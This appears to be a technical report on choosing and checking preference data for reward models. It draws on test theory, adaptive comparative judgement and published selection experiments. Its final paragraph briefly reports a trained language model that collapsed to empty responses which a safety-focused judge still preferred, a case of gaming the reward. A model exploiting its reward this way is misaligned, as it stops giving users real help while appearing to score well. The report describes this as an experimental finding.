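In testing, an item shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Comparing people of equal ability is necessary because one group may know more than the other. A common method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, divides people into ability bands, calculates the odds ratio between the groups within each band and combines the results.

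For preference data, the developer can match on the model's prediction instead. Suppose some medical comparisons set a cautious response against a more direct one, and 20 labels from annotators with medical training and 40 from other annotators fall into each of two bands:

| Predicted chance of choosing the cautious response | With medical training | Without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 15 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 3.0 |
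| 60% to 80% | 18 of 20 | 28 of 40 | 3.9 |

The combined odds ratio is 3.3, which corresponds to a difference in score of about 1.2, with a margin of error of about 1. If the two groups had differed in opposite directions in the two bands, the combined ratio could have been close to 1 despite these differences. Testing organizations call this a nonuniform difference and check for it separately.

Test developers usually review an item like this and may remove it, since the exam isn't supposed to measure group membership. A reward model's developer should be slower to remove a comparison. The groups may understand a word differently, which better wording would fix. But annotators with medical training may also have noticed a risk that the others missed, which would make the comparison among the most useful in the dataset.

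### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, so the preferences it predicts can't form a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each difference in score is 1, and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Suppose annotators instead prefer C to A 73% of the time. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. Entropy sampling will therefore select these pairs for more labels, even though annotators have a clear preference on each.

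A circle found from one label per pair does not show that the model is wrong, since noise also produces circles. Even if the model is exactly right and annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 88%, about 13% of such triples will be circular. A better test adds the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which should sum to 0 under the model. If each of these three preferences instead holds 73% of the time, the sum is 3. With 20 labels per pair, its standard error is 0.87, so 60 labels are enough to establish one circle. That is practical for a few suspicious triples.

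Circular preferences can arise when annotators apply several criteria at once. Suppose three responses have accuracy levels 1, 2 and 3 and friendliness levels 3, 2 and 1. An annotator who overlooks small gaps in accuracy picks the friendlier response when the accuracy gap is 1 and the more accurate response when it is 2. The first response then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, even though the annotator may be applying the same rule every time. Asking about accuracy and friendliness separately would reveal the rule, but collecting more labels of the same kind would not.

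A mixed population can produce circular preferences in aggregate even if no individual annotator has them. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for differences between annotators, argues that training on pooled data fits an average rater who may not match any real one. It focuses mainly on differences in how people use a 0 to 100 rating scale. If one person's ratings run from 40 to 60 and another's from 0 to 100, a ten-point gap doesn't mean the same thing for both. Asking people to choose between two responses avoids most of this problem, but training still averages over people who want different things. *PEBS* also cites a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues in which the best reward models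 reached 75.9% on a benchmark of individual users' preferences. Some of the remaining errors will be due to noise in the labels, so the figure doesn't show how much modeling individual differences could improve the score.

### How selection can hide the error

Adaptive selection can make a wrong model harder to correct, because the model helps decide which data the developer sees. Suppose annotators like medium-length responses best. Short, medium and long responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true scores of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model has a single weight for length, currently estimated at 0:

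| Comparison | Information according to the model | Actual chance that the longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 0.25 | 73% |
| Medium and long | 0.25 | 27% |
| Short and long | 1.00 | 50% |

D-optimal selection favors comparing short with long, which appears four times as informative. The labels split 50-50, as predicted. The estimate stays at 0 while its standard error shrinks, and every check based on these labels shows an excellent fit. The developer would conclude that length doesn't matter.

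Two groups of annotators with opposite preferences have a similar effect. If half the annotators have a length weight of 1 and the other half have −1, the average probability of choosing the longer response is 50% for any difference in length. The fit looks good even on randomly chosen comparisons, and the split is visible only when each annotator's labels are examined separately.

Random comparisons would expose the first error quickly. In 40 comparisons of short and medium responses, the medium response should win about 29 times instead of the predicted 20, a difference of nearly three standard errors. More adaptively selected labels would not expose the error, because they would keep coming from the one comparison where the model happens to be right.

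### Disagreement that isn't carelessness

All these checks measure distance from the majority. In the earlier example, 24 annotators always prefer concise responses and 16 always prefer detailed ones, so the model gives the concise response a 60% chance of being chosen. After 20 such comparisons, an annotator in the minority has never chosen the response the model favors and has an lz of −5.5. The random clicker, who has chosen it 10 times, has an lz of −0.9. A developer who removed annotators with low values would drop the person with a consistent opinion and keep the random clicker.

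Removing the minority's labels would also make predictions more accurate on the remaining labels and raise the estimated reliability of the scores. Both improvements would occur even if the removed labels were valid, so neither is evidence against those labels.

If the model were right, the full set of lz values would cluster around 0. In this example, each of the 24 annotators in the majority agrees 20 times when the model expects 12, for an lz of +3.7. Two separate clusters, one well above 0 and one well below, suggest two groups of annotators rather than a few careless individuals.

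*Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* used simulations to show that in testing, too, false alarms could become much more common at particular trait levels when the assumed item model was wrong. For a reward model, the equivalent would be checks that keep flagging careful annotators with particular tastes.

Repeated comparisons, which the developer already needs for estimating reliability, also tell these cases apart:

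| Situation | Same annotator makes the same choice twice | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, everyone undecided | 50% | 50% |
| 24 always prefer one response, 16 the other | 100% | 51% |
| Clear winner, careful annotators right 95% of the time | 91% | 91% |
| Clear winner, annotator clicking at random | 50% | 50% with a careful annotator |

Near-ties can be told apart from opposed groups only by having the same person judge the same comparison more than once. Real annotators don't fit either case neatly, as the 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a related diagnostic, the annotator's inconsistency ratio, for judging whether labels express real preferences, and examines how the ratio varies across domains and affects the aggregated result. A high ratio in one domain may mean that people have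 no settled preference there, in which case replacing the annotators wouldn't help.

Someone who always picks the longer response without reading is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't prove care either. The developer should ask people for their reasons before excluding them. *Detection of aberrant item score patterns in a computerized personality test* (2010) studied 428 people who took an adaptive personality test for career development. Combining CUSUM charts with interviews and other personality measures showed that similar trait estimates could have different interpretations. Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop warn against using statistical evidence alone to accuse an examinee of cheating.

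### How many checks to reserve

In the invented project, the developer can reserve 500 of the 2,000 labels, using 200 for clear comparisons, 200 for randomly chosen ones and 100 for repeats.

A clear comparison needs a winner that doesn't depend on the reward model. For example, one response might answer the question while the other answers a different question. Suppose careful annotators get these comparisons right 95% of the time and random clickers 50%. Each annotator gets five clear comparisons, spread over the first three batches so that problems show up early. Anyone who gets three or fewer right receives five more, and the developer investigates those with at most seven right out of ten. This procedure flags 80% of random clickers and wrongly flags about one careful annotator in 170. Without the second round, it would flag 81% of random clickers but also one careful annotator in 44.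 The second round adds very few comparisons because few careful annotators reach it.

The figures depend on the comparisons being as clear as assumed. If careful annotators judge only 85% of them correctly, one in six annotators would fail the first round. The developer should try the clear comparisons on a few trusted people first and discard any they disagree on.

The number of random comparisons depends on how large an error the developer wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between the predicted and actual rate of choosing a response, the number of labels is about

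n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / δ²

At p = 0.5, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes 196 labels, and detecting a difference of 20 points takes 49. If the 200 random comparisons followed the mix of subjects, medicine would get 20, enough to detect only differences of about 31 points or more. Giving each subject 50 lowers the smallest detectable difference to 20 points. Each batch then needs five comparisons per subject, drawn at random from all the candidates in that subject.

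The 100 repeats show how consistent annotators are as a group, with a margin of error of about nine points. Each repeat should come at least one batch after the original, with the two responses in swapped positions, and the set should include both near-ties and clearer cases. Two or three repeats per person are too few to measure any individual's consistency well, so the developer should save some for annotators whom another check has flagged.

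These checks reduce the training value of the budget by less than a quarter, because the random labels also train the reward model. If an adaptively selected label is worth two random ones, the 200 random labels are worth 100 adaptively selected ones, a loss of 100. If the clear comparisons and repeats add nothing to training, the total loss is about 400 labels, or 20%. Some of this loss comes from using adaptive selection, since random selection would supply the random comparisons anyway, along with many lopsided ones.

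### Retraining, re-labeling or changing the model

The evidence from these checks should determine the remedy:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An annotator fails the clear comparisons and often answers far too fast | Have others re-label that person's comparisons |
| Predictions fail on random comparisons in one subject, and repeats are consistent | Retrain with the random labels, then test on new ones |
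| Choices shift after a guideline change | Re-label the affected earlier comparisons or leave them out |
| Groups differ consistently on the same comparisons | Let the weights differ between groups |
| Well-measured preferences form circles | Ask about each criterion separately |

Re-labeling one annotator's work requires 50 new labels, and the replacement annotator should come from the same group so that the quotas still hold. Re-labeling does not help with an ambiguous prompt until someone has rewritten the prompt.

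Deciding whether to retrain the model or change it is harder, because the same finding can call for either. Suppose the randomly chosen coding comparisons show that annotators choose the shorter program 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%. The developer adds these labels to the training data, retrains, and checks the new predictions on randomly chosen coding comparisons from the next few batches. If the gap has closed, the model only needed more data. If the gap stays at about 20 points while the model's standard errors keep shrinking, the model can't represent what annotators are responding to, and more labels won't fix it. In the example of medium-length responses, the model needs a feature for squared length. With a deep reward model, the developer may have to retrain the representation as well as the final layer.

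## Estimating scores and reliability after adaptive selection

After fitting the reward model for the last time, the developer needs to know how far to trust it. Adaptive selection can distort both the scores and the usual measures of their quality. Exam researchers learned this from adaptive comparative judgement, where some impressive early reliability figures turned out to be much too high. That method is the closest precedent for choosing preference data adaptively, because it also fits the Bradley-Terry model to pairs chosen using earlier judgments.

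### Adaptive comparative judgement

In adaptive comparative judgement, judges see two pieces of student work and decide which is better, without giving marks. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the original procedure, developed in a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. The software paired the work at random in the first round. In the next three rounds it used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which matches pieces that have won equally often. After that, it estimated a score for each piece and looked for pairs whose scores were about 0.67 apart. At that distance the better piece wins two times out of three, and a comparison gives about 90% of the maximum information about the two scores.

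The largest early studies reported very high reliability. Kimbell's project had 28 judges compare 357 design portfolios and reported a reliability of 0.95. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays on flood management, after 23 teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons, or 2.2% of all possible pairs. Two examiners' marks for answers to a similar question correlated at only 0.59.

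These figures are values of scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences:

SSR = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

The geography scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical standard error of 0.81, so SSR was (24.6 − 0.66) / 24.6, or 0.97. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) contrasts this with true reliability, the squared correlation between the estimated and the true scores. Researchers can calculate true reliability only in simulations, where they know the true scores.

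The spread of the geography scores should have raised suspicion. The best essay scored 10.5 and the worst −12.7, so the model predicts that the worst would beat the best about once in 12 billion comparisons. If the scores are roughly normal, two essays picked at random differ by 5.6 on average, and at that gap judges would prefer the better one 99.6% of the time, though people rarely agree that well about essays. The scores also correlated only 0.63 with the actual exam marks, although Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest that the examiners' marking may have been inconsistent.

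### How coin tosses can look reliable

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate SSR substantially. Random data, whose true reliability is zero, produced SSR values above 0.8.

Suppose all the essays are equally good and every judgment is a coin toss. Half the essays win in the first round by luck. In the second round the software pairs these winners with each other, and half of them win again. Because they have beaten a winner, the model gives them a higher score than two wins against average opponents would earn. Similarly, essays that lose to other first-round losers get very low scores. In later rounds the software rarely pairs the top essays with the bottom ones. A few such comparisons would split about evenly and show that the essays don't differ in quality.

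We can estimate the size of the effect. An essay's score is roughly the average score of its opponents plus the log odds of its win rate. For an essay that wins 12 of 20 comparisons, the log odds are 0.41. If its opponents average 0, its score is 0.41. But if adaptive pairing gives it opponents whose average score is half its own, the score has to satisfy

score = 0.5 × score + 0.41

and is therefore 0.81, twice as high. The same doubling applies to every essay, so the variance of the scores is four times as large. The standard errors don't grow with it if the software calculates them as if the opponents' scores were known, because the pairs still look close. With 20 coin tosses per essay, the results are:

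| Opponents' average score, as a share of the essay's own | Variance of the scores | Average squared standard error | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random pairing) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

### The same essays, paired in two ways

Alastair Pollitt, who had introduced the method, objected that the simulations did not resemble real judging. Earlier adaptive studies couldn't settle the matter, because the spread of their scores might itself have been inflated. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore collected new judgments of English essays. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, who later reanalyzed the data, give the details of the design:

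| | Adaptive pairs | All against all | Non-adaptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 150 | 20 of the 150 | The same 150 |
| Judges | 18 | From the same group | 16 others |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 17 | 13.3 |
| Reliability | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The adaptive pairs came from a version of the progressive method, so the early ones were mostly random. The all-against-all comparisons are the best evidence of inflation, since they involved the same group of judges. The gap between 0.82 and 0.70 is harder to interpret. Adaptive pairing may have really improved precision, but the judges in the non-adaptive study were different people and may have agreed less.

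Adaptive selection did not bring the scores closer to outside evidence. Vitello and Bramley compared the adaptive and non-adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks for the same essays and for a different essay. The non-adaptive scores correlated slightly more strongly with these marks.

The standard deviations also suggest that the adaptive scores were stretched. The standard deviation was 4.65 for the adaptive scores and 1.77 for the non-adaptive ones, but only 1.52 when all the data were combined. For the adaptive scores, an SSR of 0.97 implies an average squared error of about 0.65. With the same error and a standard deviation of 1.52, SSR would be about 0.72.

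### Changes to the algorithm

The company behind the software had meanwhile found that SSR could overstate reliability. Kimbell describes a study in which two teams of judges ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. SSR was 0.95, which suggests a correlation of about 0.95 between the two sets of scores, but the actual correlation was 0.64. The gap was much smaller in two studies of mathematics that used the same algorithm, where SSR was around 0.9 and the correlations between teams were 0.86 and 0.87.

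Kimbell reports that Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who worked on the software, then ran simulations and recommended two changes. The software should pair pieces at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart instead of 0.67, and users should not trust SSR until after 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. The company that now owns the algorithm has adopted the recommendations.

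Bramley also questioned whether adaptivity was still worth it, and a short calculation suggests the doubt is justified. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, a random pair gives 0.125 units of information on average. A pair 1.5 apart gives 0.149, only about a fifth more, and a pair 2.5 apart gives 0.070, much less than a random pair. In simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing, but the judges in that case discriminated very sharply, with a standard deviation of 6.6.

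Hamilton and Tawn report that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of concerns about reliability. They regard this as a loss, since adaptively chosen pairs contain more information, and propose correcting the estimates instead.

### Penalties and the bootstrap

Scores need some correction even when pairs are chosen at random. If an essay wins all its comparisons, its most probable score is infinite. To pull extreme scores toward the middle, software adds a penalty that acts like a small adjustment to each essay's number of wins.

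Hamilton and Tawn compared four penalties in a simulation with 100 items and 20 rounds. They ran it 1,000 times for each combination of pairing method (random or Swiss) and true score distribution (three in all). With random pairs, all four penalties kept the bias small. With Swiss pairs, the scores were too high for strong items and too low for weak items under every penalty, and only the α-adjustment reduced this bias effectively. It also kept the standard deviation of the scores close to the true value of 2.

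The most widely used penalty in this field, the ε-adjustment, changes the number of wins by

0.3 × (1 − 2 × win rate)

With adaptive pairing, strong items face strong opponents and win little more than half the time, so the ε-adjustment barely penalizes them. The α-adjustment replaces the win rate with an item's average chance of beating all the other items, including those it was never compared with. If a strong item wins 12 of 20 comparisons but has an average 90% chance of beating the other items, the ε-adjustment subtracts 0.06 wins and the α-adjustment subtracts 0.24.

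The reanalysis of the English essays shows how much depends on this choice. These are the standard deviations of the scores:

| Method | Adaptive pairs | Non-adaptive pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's penalty, based on the information matrix | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Ties with an imaginary average essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
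| α-adjustment, strength 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, strength 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

All the methods give similar estimates when they use the full data, but their estimates range from 1.43 to 4.60 when they use only the adaptive pairs. No single strength of the α-adjustment suits every pairing scheme, because the strength of 0.5 needed to correct the adaptive scores compressed the non-adaptive scores too much.

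Hamilton and Tawn therefore add a bootstrap, which estimates the bias by simulation and subtracts it. They treat the estimated scores as if they were true, simulate new judgments from them, and let the same pairing algorithm choose the pairs. Only the random first round stays as it was. They then estimate the scores again from the simulated judgments. For example, if an item's estimated score is 3.0 and its average score in the simulations is 3.6, the estimated bias is 0.6 and the corrected score is 2.4. With 40 simulations per assessment, the bootstrap brought the bias close to zero for all the penalties and distributions they tested. They could not try it on the English essays because it requires the exact pairing algorithm, which they did not have for that data.

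### A parallel dispute in market research

Conjoint analysis is a survey method that estimates how much each feature of a product, such as its price or size, contributes to people's preferences. These contributions, called partworths, correspond to a reward model's weights. In this respect, conjoint analysis is closer to reward modeling than essay judging is, because in essay judging every essay has its own score.

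Many adaptive surveys ask people to compare two products that seem about equally attractive given their earlier answers. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that when people rate how strongly they prefer one product, choosing pairs this way makes small partworths come out too high relative to large ones.

Here is a simplified example of how this can happen. Each answer equals the true value of a feature plus or minus 1, with equal probability. If the first answer is 0, the products seem equally attractive, so the survey asks once more and averages the two answers. For a feature worth 1, the first answer is 0 or 2. The survey keeps a 2, but it asks again after a 0, which raises the estimate to 0.5 on average. The final estimate is therefore 1.25 on average. For a feature worth 5, the first answer is 4 or 6, so the survey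 never asks again, and the estimate is correct on average. The survey overestimates the less important feature because it asks again only after an error that makes the feature look unimportant.

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* replies with the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the information in the data about the unknown values. This function is the same whether the survey chose its questions adaptively or followed a fixed list, so an analyst who follows the principle can ignore how the questions were chosen. Hamilton and Tawn derive the same result for comparative judgement. They show that a given set of judgements leads to the same scores whether or not the pairs were chosen adaptively, but add that adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of judgements more common.

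Both sides can be right because they make different claims. Hauser and Toubia ask what happens on average if a survey is repeated many times with the same true values. The reply concerns what to believe after seeing one set of answers. If small values are more common, a feature with an answer of 2 is more likely to be an overrated 1 than an underrated 3, so a Bayesian analyst with an accurate prior would lower the estimate. These estimates are right on average across all features, but those for features with a particular true value can still be biased. With an inaccurate prior, the estimates may not be right even on average across all features, and Hauser and Toubia found that shrinking the estimates toward an average did not remove the relative bias.

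The Bayesian argument applies to a reward model only if the developer's final fit includes all the labels that guided the selection, including those from the random first batch. If the developer leaves some out, the choice of comparisons depends on information that the likelihood no longer contains.

### What carries over to reward models

The stretching may be much milder in a reward model, because every label helps estimate the weights that all responses share, whereas each essay's score depends on perhaps 15 comparisons of its own. But the invented project has far fewer labels than weights, so its estimates depend heavily on the prior. None of the simulations above covers that situation.

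Uniform stretching would do limited harm. If every score is 1.5 times too large, the ranking of responses stays the same, but a true difference of 1 appears as 1.5, and the predicted preference rate is 82% instead of 73%. The language model would also drift further from its original version than intended during training, because the penalty for drifting would be too weak relative to the rewards. The developer can fix both problems by dividing all the scores by 1.5.

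The kind of bias Hauser and Toubia describe is worse because it can change the ranking. Suppose the true weights are 5 for accuracy and 1 for length, and one response is 1 unit more accurate while the other is 4.5 units longer. The more accurate response should lead by 0.5. If the length weight is estimated as 1.25 and the accuracy weight as 5, the longer response leads by about 0.6, and dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't correct the order.

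The developer can check for both kinds of bias with the bootstrap because, unlike many users of judging platforms, the developer has the full selection code. In each simulation, the current reward model generates labels for the same first batch, the code selects the other nine batches from the resulting estimates, and the developer compares the final weights with the ones that generated the labels. Forty simulations need 360 selections but no new annotation, and ordinary hardware can run them if only the final layer changes. However, the simulated annotators follow the reward model exactly, so the bootstrap can't reveal that the model lacks a feature people care about.

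### Testing on randomly drawn comparisons

Even if the weights are unbiased, the developer can't use accuracy on adaptively selected comparisons as an estimate of accuracy on the whole pool. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 90% of choices in the easy half of the pool and 60% in the hard half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If entropy sampling fills a batch with 90% hard comparisons, the accuracy on that batch is 63%. If D-optimal selection fills it with 80% easy ones, the accuracy is 84%. Accuracy may also change from one batch to the next only because the algorithm selected a different mix of comparisons.

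These comparisons are also unfair for ranking models. If they were chosen because one model's predictions were uncertain, they are concentrated on that model's weak points. A second model that is equally accurate overall has different weak points and will probably score higher on these comparisons.

When selection is partly random, the developer can sometimes correct for it with weights. A comparison that had a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times, and one that was certain to be selected counts once. But D-optimal selection and the greedy methods are not random, so most candidates could not have entered the batch, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

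The developer can solve this by drawing a test set at random from the whole pool before adaptive selection begins. The invented project already reserves 200 random comparisons, 50 per subject, for checking the model. These can serve as the test set only if the developer keeps them out of training and selection until the final evaluation, and replaces any that have been used to repair the model. After the evaluation, the developer can add the test labels to the training data and train the version that goes into use.

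Because the subjects have equal numbers of test comparisons but unequal shares of the pool, the developer has to weight the results. If accuracy is 80% for advice, 75% for coding, 75% for factual questions and 55% for medicine, the simple average is 71%. The weighted average is

0.4 × 80% + 0.3 × 75% + 0.2 × 75% + 0.1 × 55% = 75%

With 200 labels, the margin of error is nearly seven points. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a bad model or a serious overestimate, but not the small improvement one batch usually brings.

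The developer can use the same labels to check whether the scores are too spread out. The developer divides all the scores by a constant, chosen to make the test labels as probable as possible. A constant near 1 means that the predicted probabilities are about right. If the constant is far from 1, the developer should estimate it on one half of the test set and check the result on the other.

### When to stop collecting labels

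Under the Rasch model, an adaptive test needs about 25 well-matched items to reach a standard error of 0.4 and about 45 to reach 0.3. Stopping at a target standard error works because calibration fixes the scale before the person starts, so the person's answers can't change it.

In comparative judgement, the scale comes from the same judgments as the scores, so a stopping rule based on SSR can be met just because the scale has stretched. In the geography study, SSR passed 0.9 by the end of round 7, after four adaptive rounds. Stopping there would have saved 44% of the comparisons, but SSR is still inflated at that point, according to the simulations Kimbell describes. RM Compare, which sells the revised algorithm, suggests in *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* starting with about ten comparisons per item, watching SSR during judging, and, when the stakes are high, continuing until it reaches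 about 0.8. Random data can also produce an SSR of 0.8, so the usefulness of this rule depends on how well inflation is prevented.

Setting the number of comparisons in advance avoids the problem, but researchers disagree about how many are needed. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analyzed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also recommend raising the usual threshold for SSR from 0.7 to 0.8. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 per item, based on simulations of how many comparisons it takes to estimate the spread of the scores accurately. Ten may be enough to rank the items, but developers of reward models need the distances between scores, so the higher figure suits them.

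Reaching a preset reliability doesn't guarantee that the scores measure the right thing. In *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026), nine examiners each made 90 comparisons among 107 law exams, which gave SSR values of 0.85 to 0.89. Over 90% of the resulting grades were within one grade of the original ones, but fewer than half were identical. Some of the mismatch comes from where the instructors drew the grade boundaries. When the researchers reviewed exams with large discrepancies, they also found signs that the examiners had often favored structure and readability over deeper legal reasoning.

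A different approach is to stop when further questions are unlikely to change the decision by much. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, developed such a rule for people choosing one option from a list. The user sets a tolerance, such as accepting an option up to 5% worse than the best, and answers questions about how many times better one option is than another. After each answer, the system calculates the probability that each rival beats the current leader by more than the tolerance, and it stops when these probabilities add up to 10% or less.

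Suppose the leader is ahead of two rivals by 0.3 and 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, each with a standard error of 0.25, and the errors are normally distributed. The probabilities that the rivals are actually better are 11.5% and 2.3%, or 13.8% in total, so without a tolerance the system would keep asking questions. A tolerance of 5% adds 0.05 to each lead. The probabilities then fall to 8.0% and 1.4%, or 9.4% in total, and the system stops.

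In simulations with 11 or 15 options, the rule saved 11% to 36% of the comparisons the system could request after an initial set. When the rule stopped the questions, the chosen option was worse than the tolerance allowed in at most 9.5% of cases, just under the nominal 10%. But the guarantee depends on the prior, and the failure rate rose to between 17% and 18% when the system assumed much less noise than there was. As in the conjoint dispute, adaptive questions don't invalidate the rule because it relies on the likelihood and the prior, not on how estimates would vary across repeated surveys.

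A reward model has to rank many future responses instead of picking one winner, but the developer can adapt the idea. The developer could take 1,000 random prompts with five unlabeled responses each and use the ensemble to estimate, for each prompt, the probability that the top-scoring response is worse than one of the others by more than 0.2. At a difference of 0.2, annotators would prefer the better response only 55% of the time. The developer could stop collecting comparisons when the average probability falls below 10%. The calculation requires no labels, but an overconfident ensemble would end the collection too early, just as an optimistic prior did in the simulations, so the developer should first check the ensemble's probabilities on randomly chosen comparisons.

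Repeatedly checking accuracy against a target also raises the chance of stopping too early. Suppose the developer decides to stop when accuracy on 200 random labels reaches 75%, and the model's true accuracy stays at 72%. A single check has about a 19% chance of reaching the target by luck. With five checks on fresh sets of labels, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. Reusing the same test set lowers this risk, but the set then no longer gives an unbiased final result. The invented project can avoid the problem by using the ensemble's estimates to decide when to stop and using the test set only once, after collection has ended.

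## Testing adaptive selection against random selection

Adaptive selection is worth the extra work only if it produces a better model than the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. Some experiments have found that it greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, and others have found no reduction. The results differ partly because some experiments train a reward model and others train the language model itself, and comparisons that suit one purpose can be poor for the other.

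### Experiments with reward models

Shen and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles the invented project. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and compared eight methods of choosing from 20,000 candidate comparisons. They used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. They did every run five times, varying random elements such as the network's starting weights. An existing reward model supplied the labels. They tested how well each newly trained model ranked 500 responses to a new prompt, and how good its top choice was.

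D-optimal selection did best on both measures, with or without past data, and worked better in small batches. The other methods, including entropy sampling, largest-difference selection and a batch version of BALD, gave less stable results. Entropy sampling improved the most when the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, probably because these responses can have similar scores and still differ in many features. But the same reward model supplied the labels and served as the standard for the test, so the experiment measured how quickly each method could learn one consistent set of preferences, which is easier than learning from 40 people.

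Zhao and Jun tested selection methods on recorded human choices. They hid the labels of a public dataset of comparisons, then revealed the labels of the comparisons each method selected, in batches of 50. They trained only the final layer of a reward model, on top of a frozen language model. Over 50 runs, their greedy rule, which selects comparisons whose winner is still in doubt, led to better predictions of held-out choices than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well at first but then almost stopped improving. Entropy sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy rule.

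Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal selection ignoring the labels, but their formula for it includes the current estimates, which depend on the labels. Another explanation is that D-optimal selection kept making the weights more precise after most of the winners were already determined. This would also fit the better result in Shen and colleagues' experiment, which measured how well a model ranks hundreds of responses, a task with many more distinctions to learn.

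Zhao and Jun also had the trained reward models choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule again did better than all five alternatives, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Zhou and Biyik tested whether the benefit of adaptive selection depends on how a reward model represents its uncertainty. On their 12 simulated control tasks, each method bought 60 labels from a pool of 150,000 comparisons, either at random or by mutual information, with 12 seeds. The labels came from a formula that made 5% to 15% of them wrong. The table shows how much adaptive selection raised the log-likelihood of the test labels, averaged over the course of a run:

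| Method for representing uncertainty | Gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a normal distribution around the trained weights) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling plausible weights for the final layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

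The ensemble gained the most from adaptive selection, but it also had more room to improve. When both methods used adaptive selection, the subspace method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Adaptive selection had added only 0.01 to the subspace method's score, so even with random selection it would have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with adaptive selection. In these tasks, a developer using an ensemble with random selection would have gained more by switching to the subspace method than by switching to adaptive selection.

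Two further results weaken the case for adaptive selection. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated labels with recorded labels from a crowd of annotators, none of the five methods did better with adaptive selection than with random selection. When they trained control policies with the reward models from the main experiment, the policies performed about equally well, even though the reward models had differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences.

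### Experiments that train the language model

The least favorable results come from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used an online version of direct preference optimization. In each cycle, the language model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, a selection rule picks pairs, a judge model labels them, and the language model learns from the labels. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with a rule based on the work of Muldrew and colleagues. The rule first picks the prompts to which the model's responses vary most, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. They did not test D-optimal selection, so their results don't contradict those of Shen and colleagues.

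The experiments covered four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, three sets of 10,000 training examples and several judges, from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Each of the 27 settings had three random seeds. The main measure was how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family, where it led by 3 to 19 percentage points. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, the model trained with random selection won 55% of its comparisons with the original model, while the one trained with adaptive selection won 49% and so showed no visible improvement from training.

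Adaptive selection had one apparent advantage. On the harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks when trained on random pairs labeled by a safety-focused reward model. With adaptive pairs, its score didn't change. The standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points, which suggests that one run collapsed and the other two were almost unaffected. By the end of one collapsed run, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge preferred them more than 70% of the time, presumably because an empty response contains nothing harmful.

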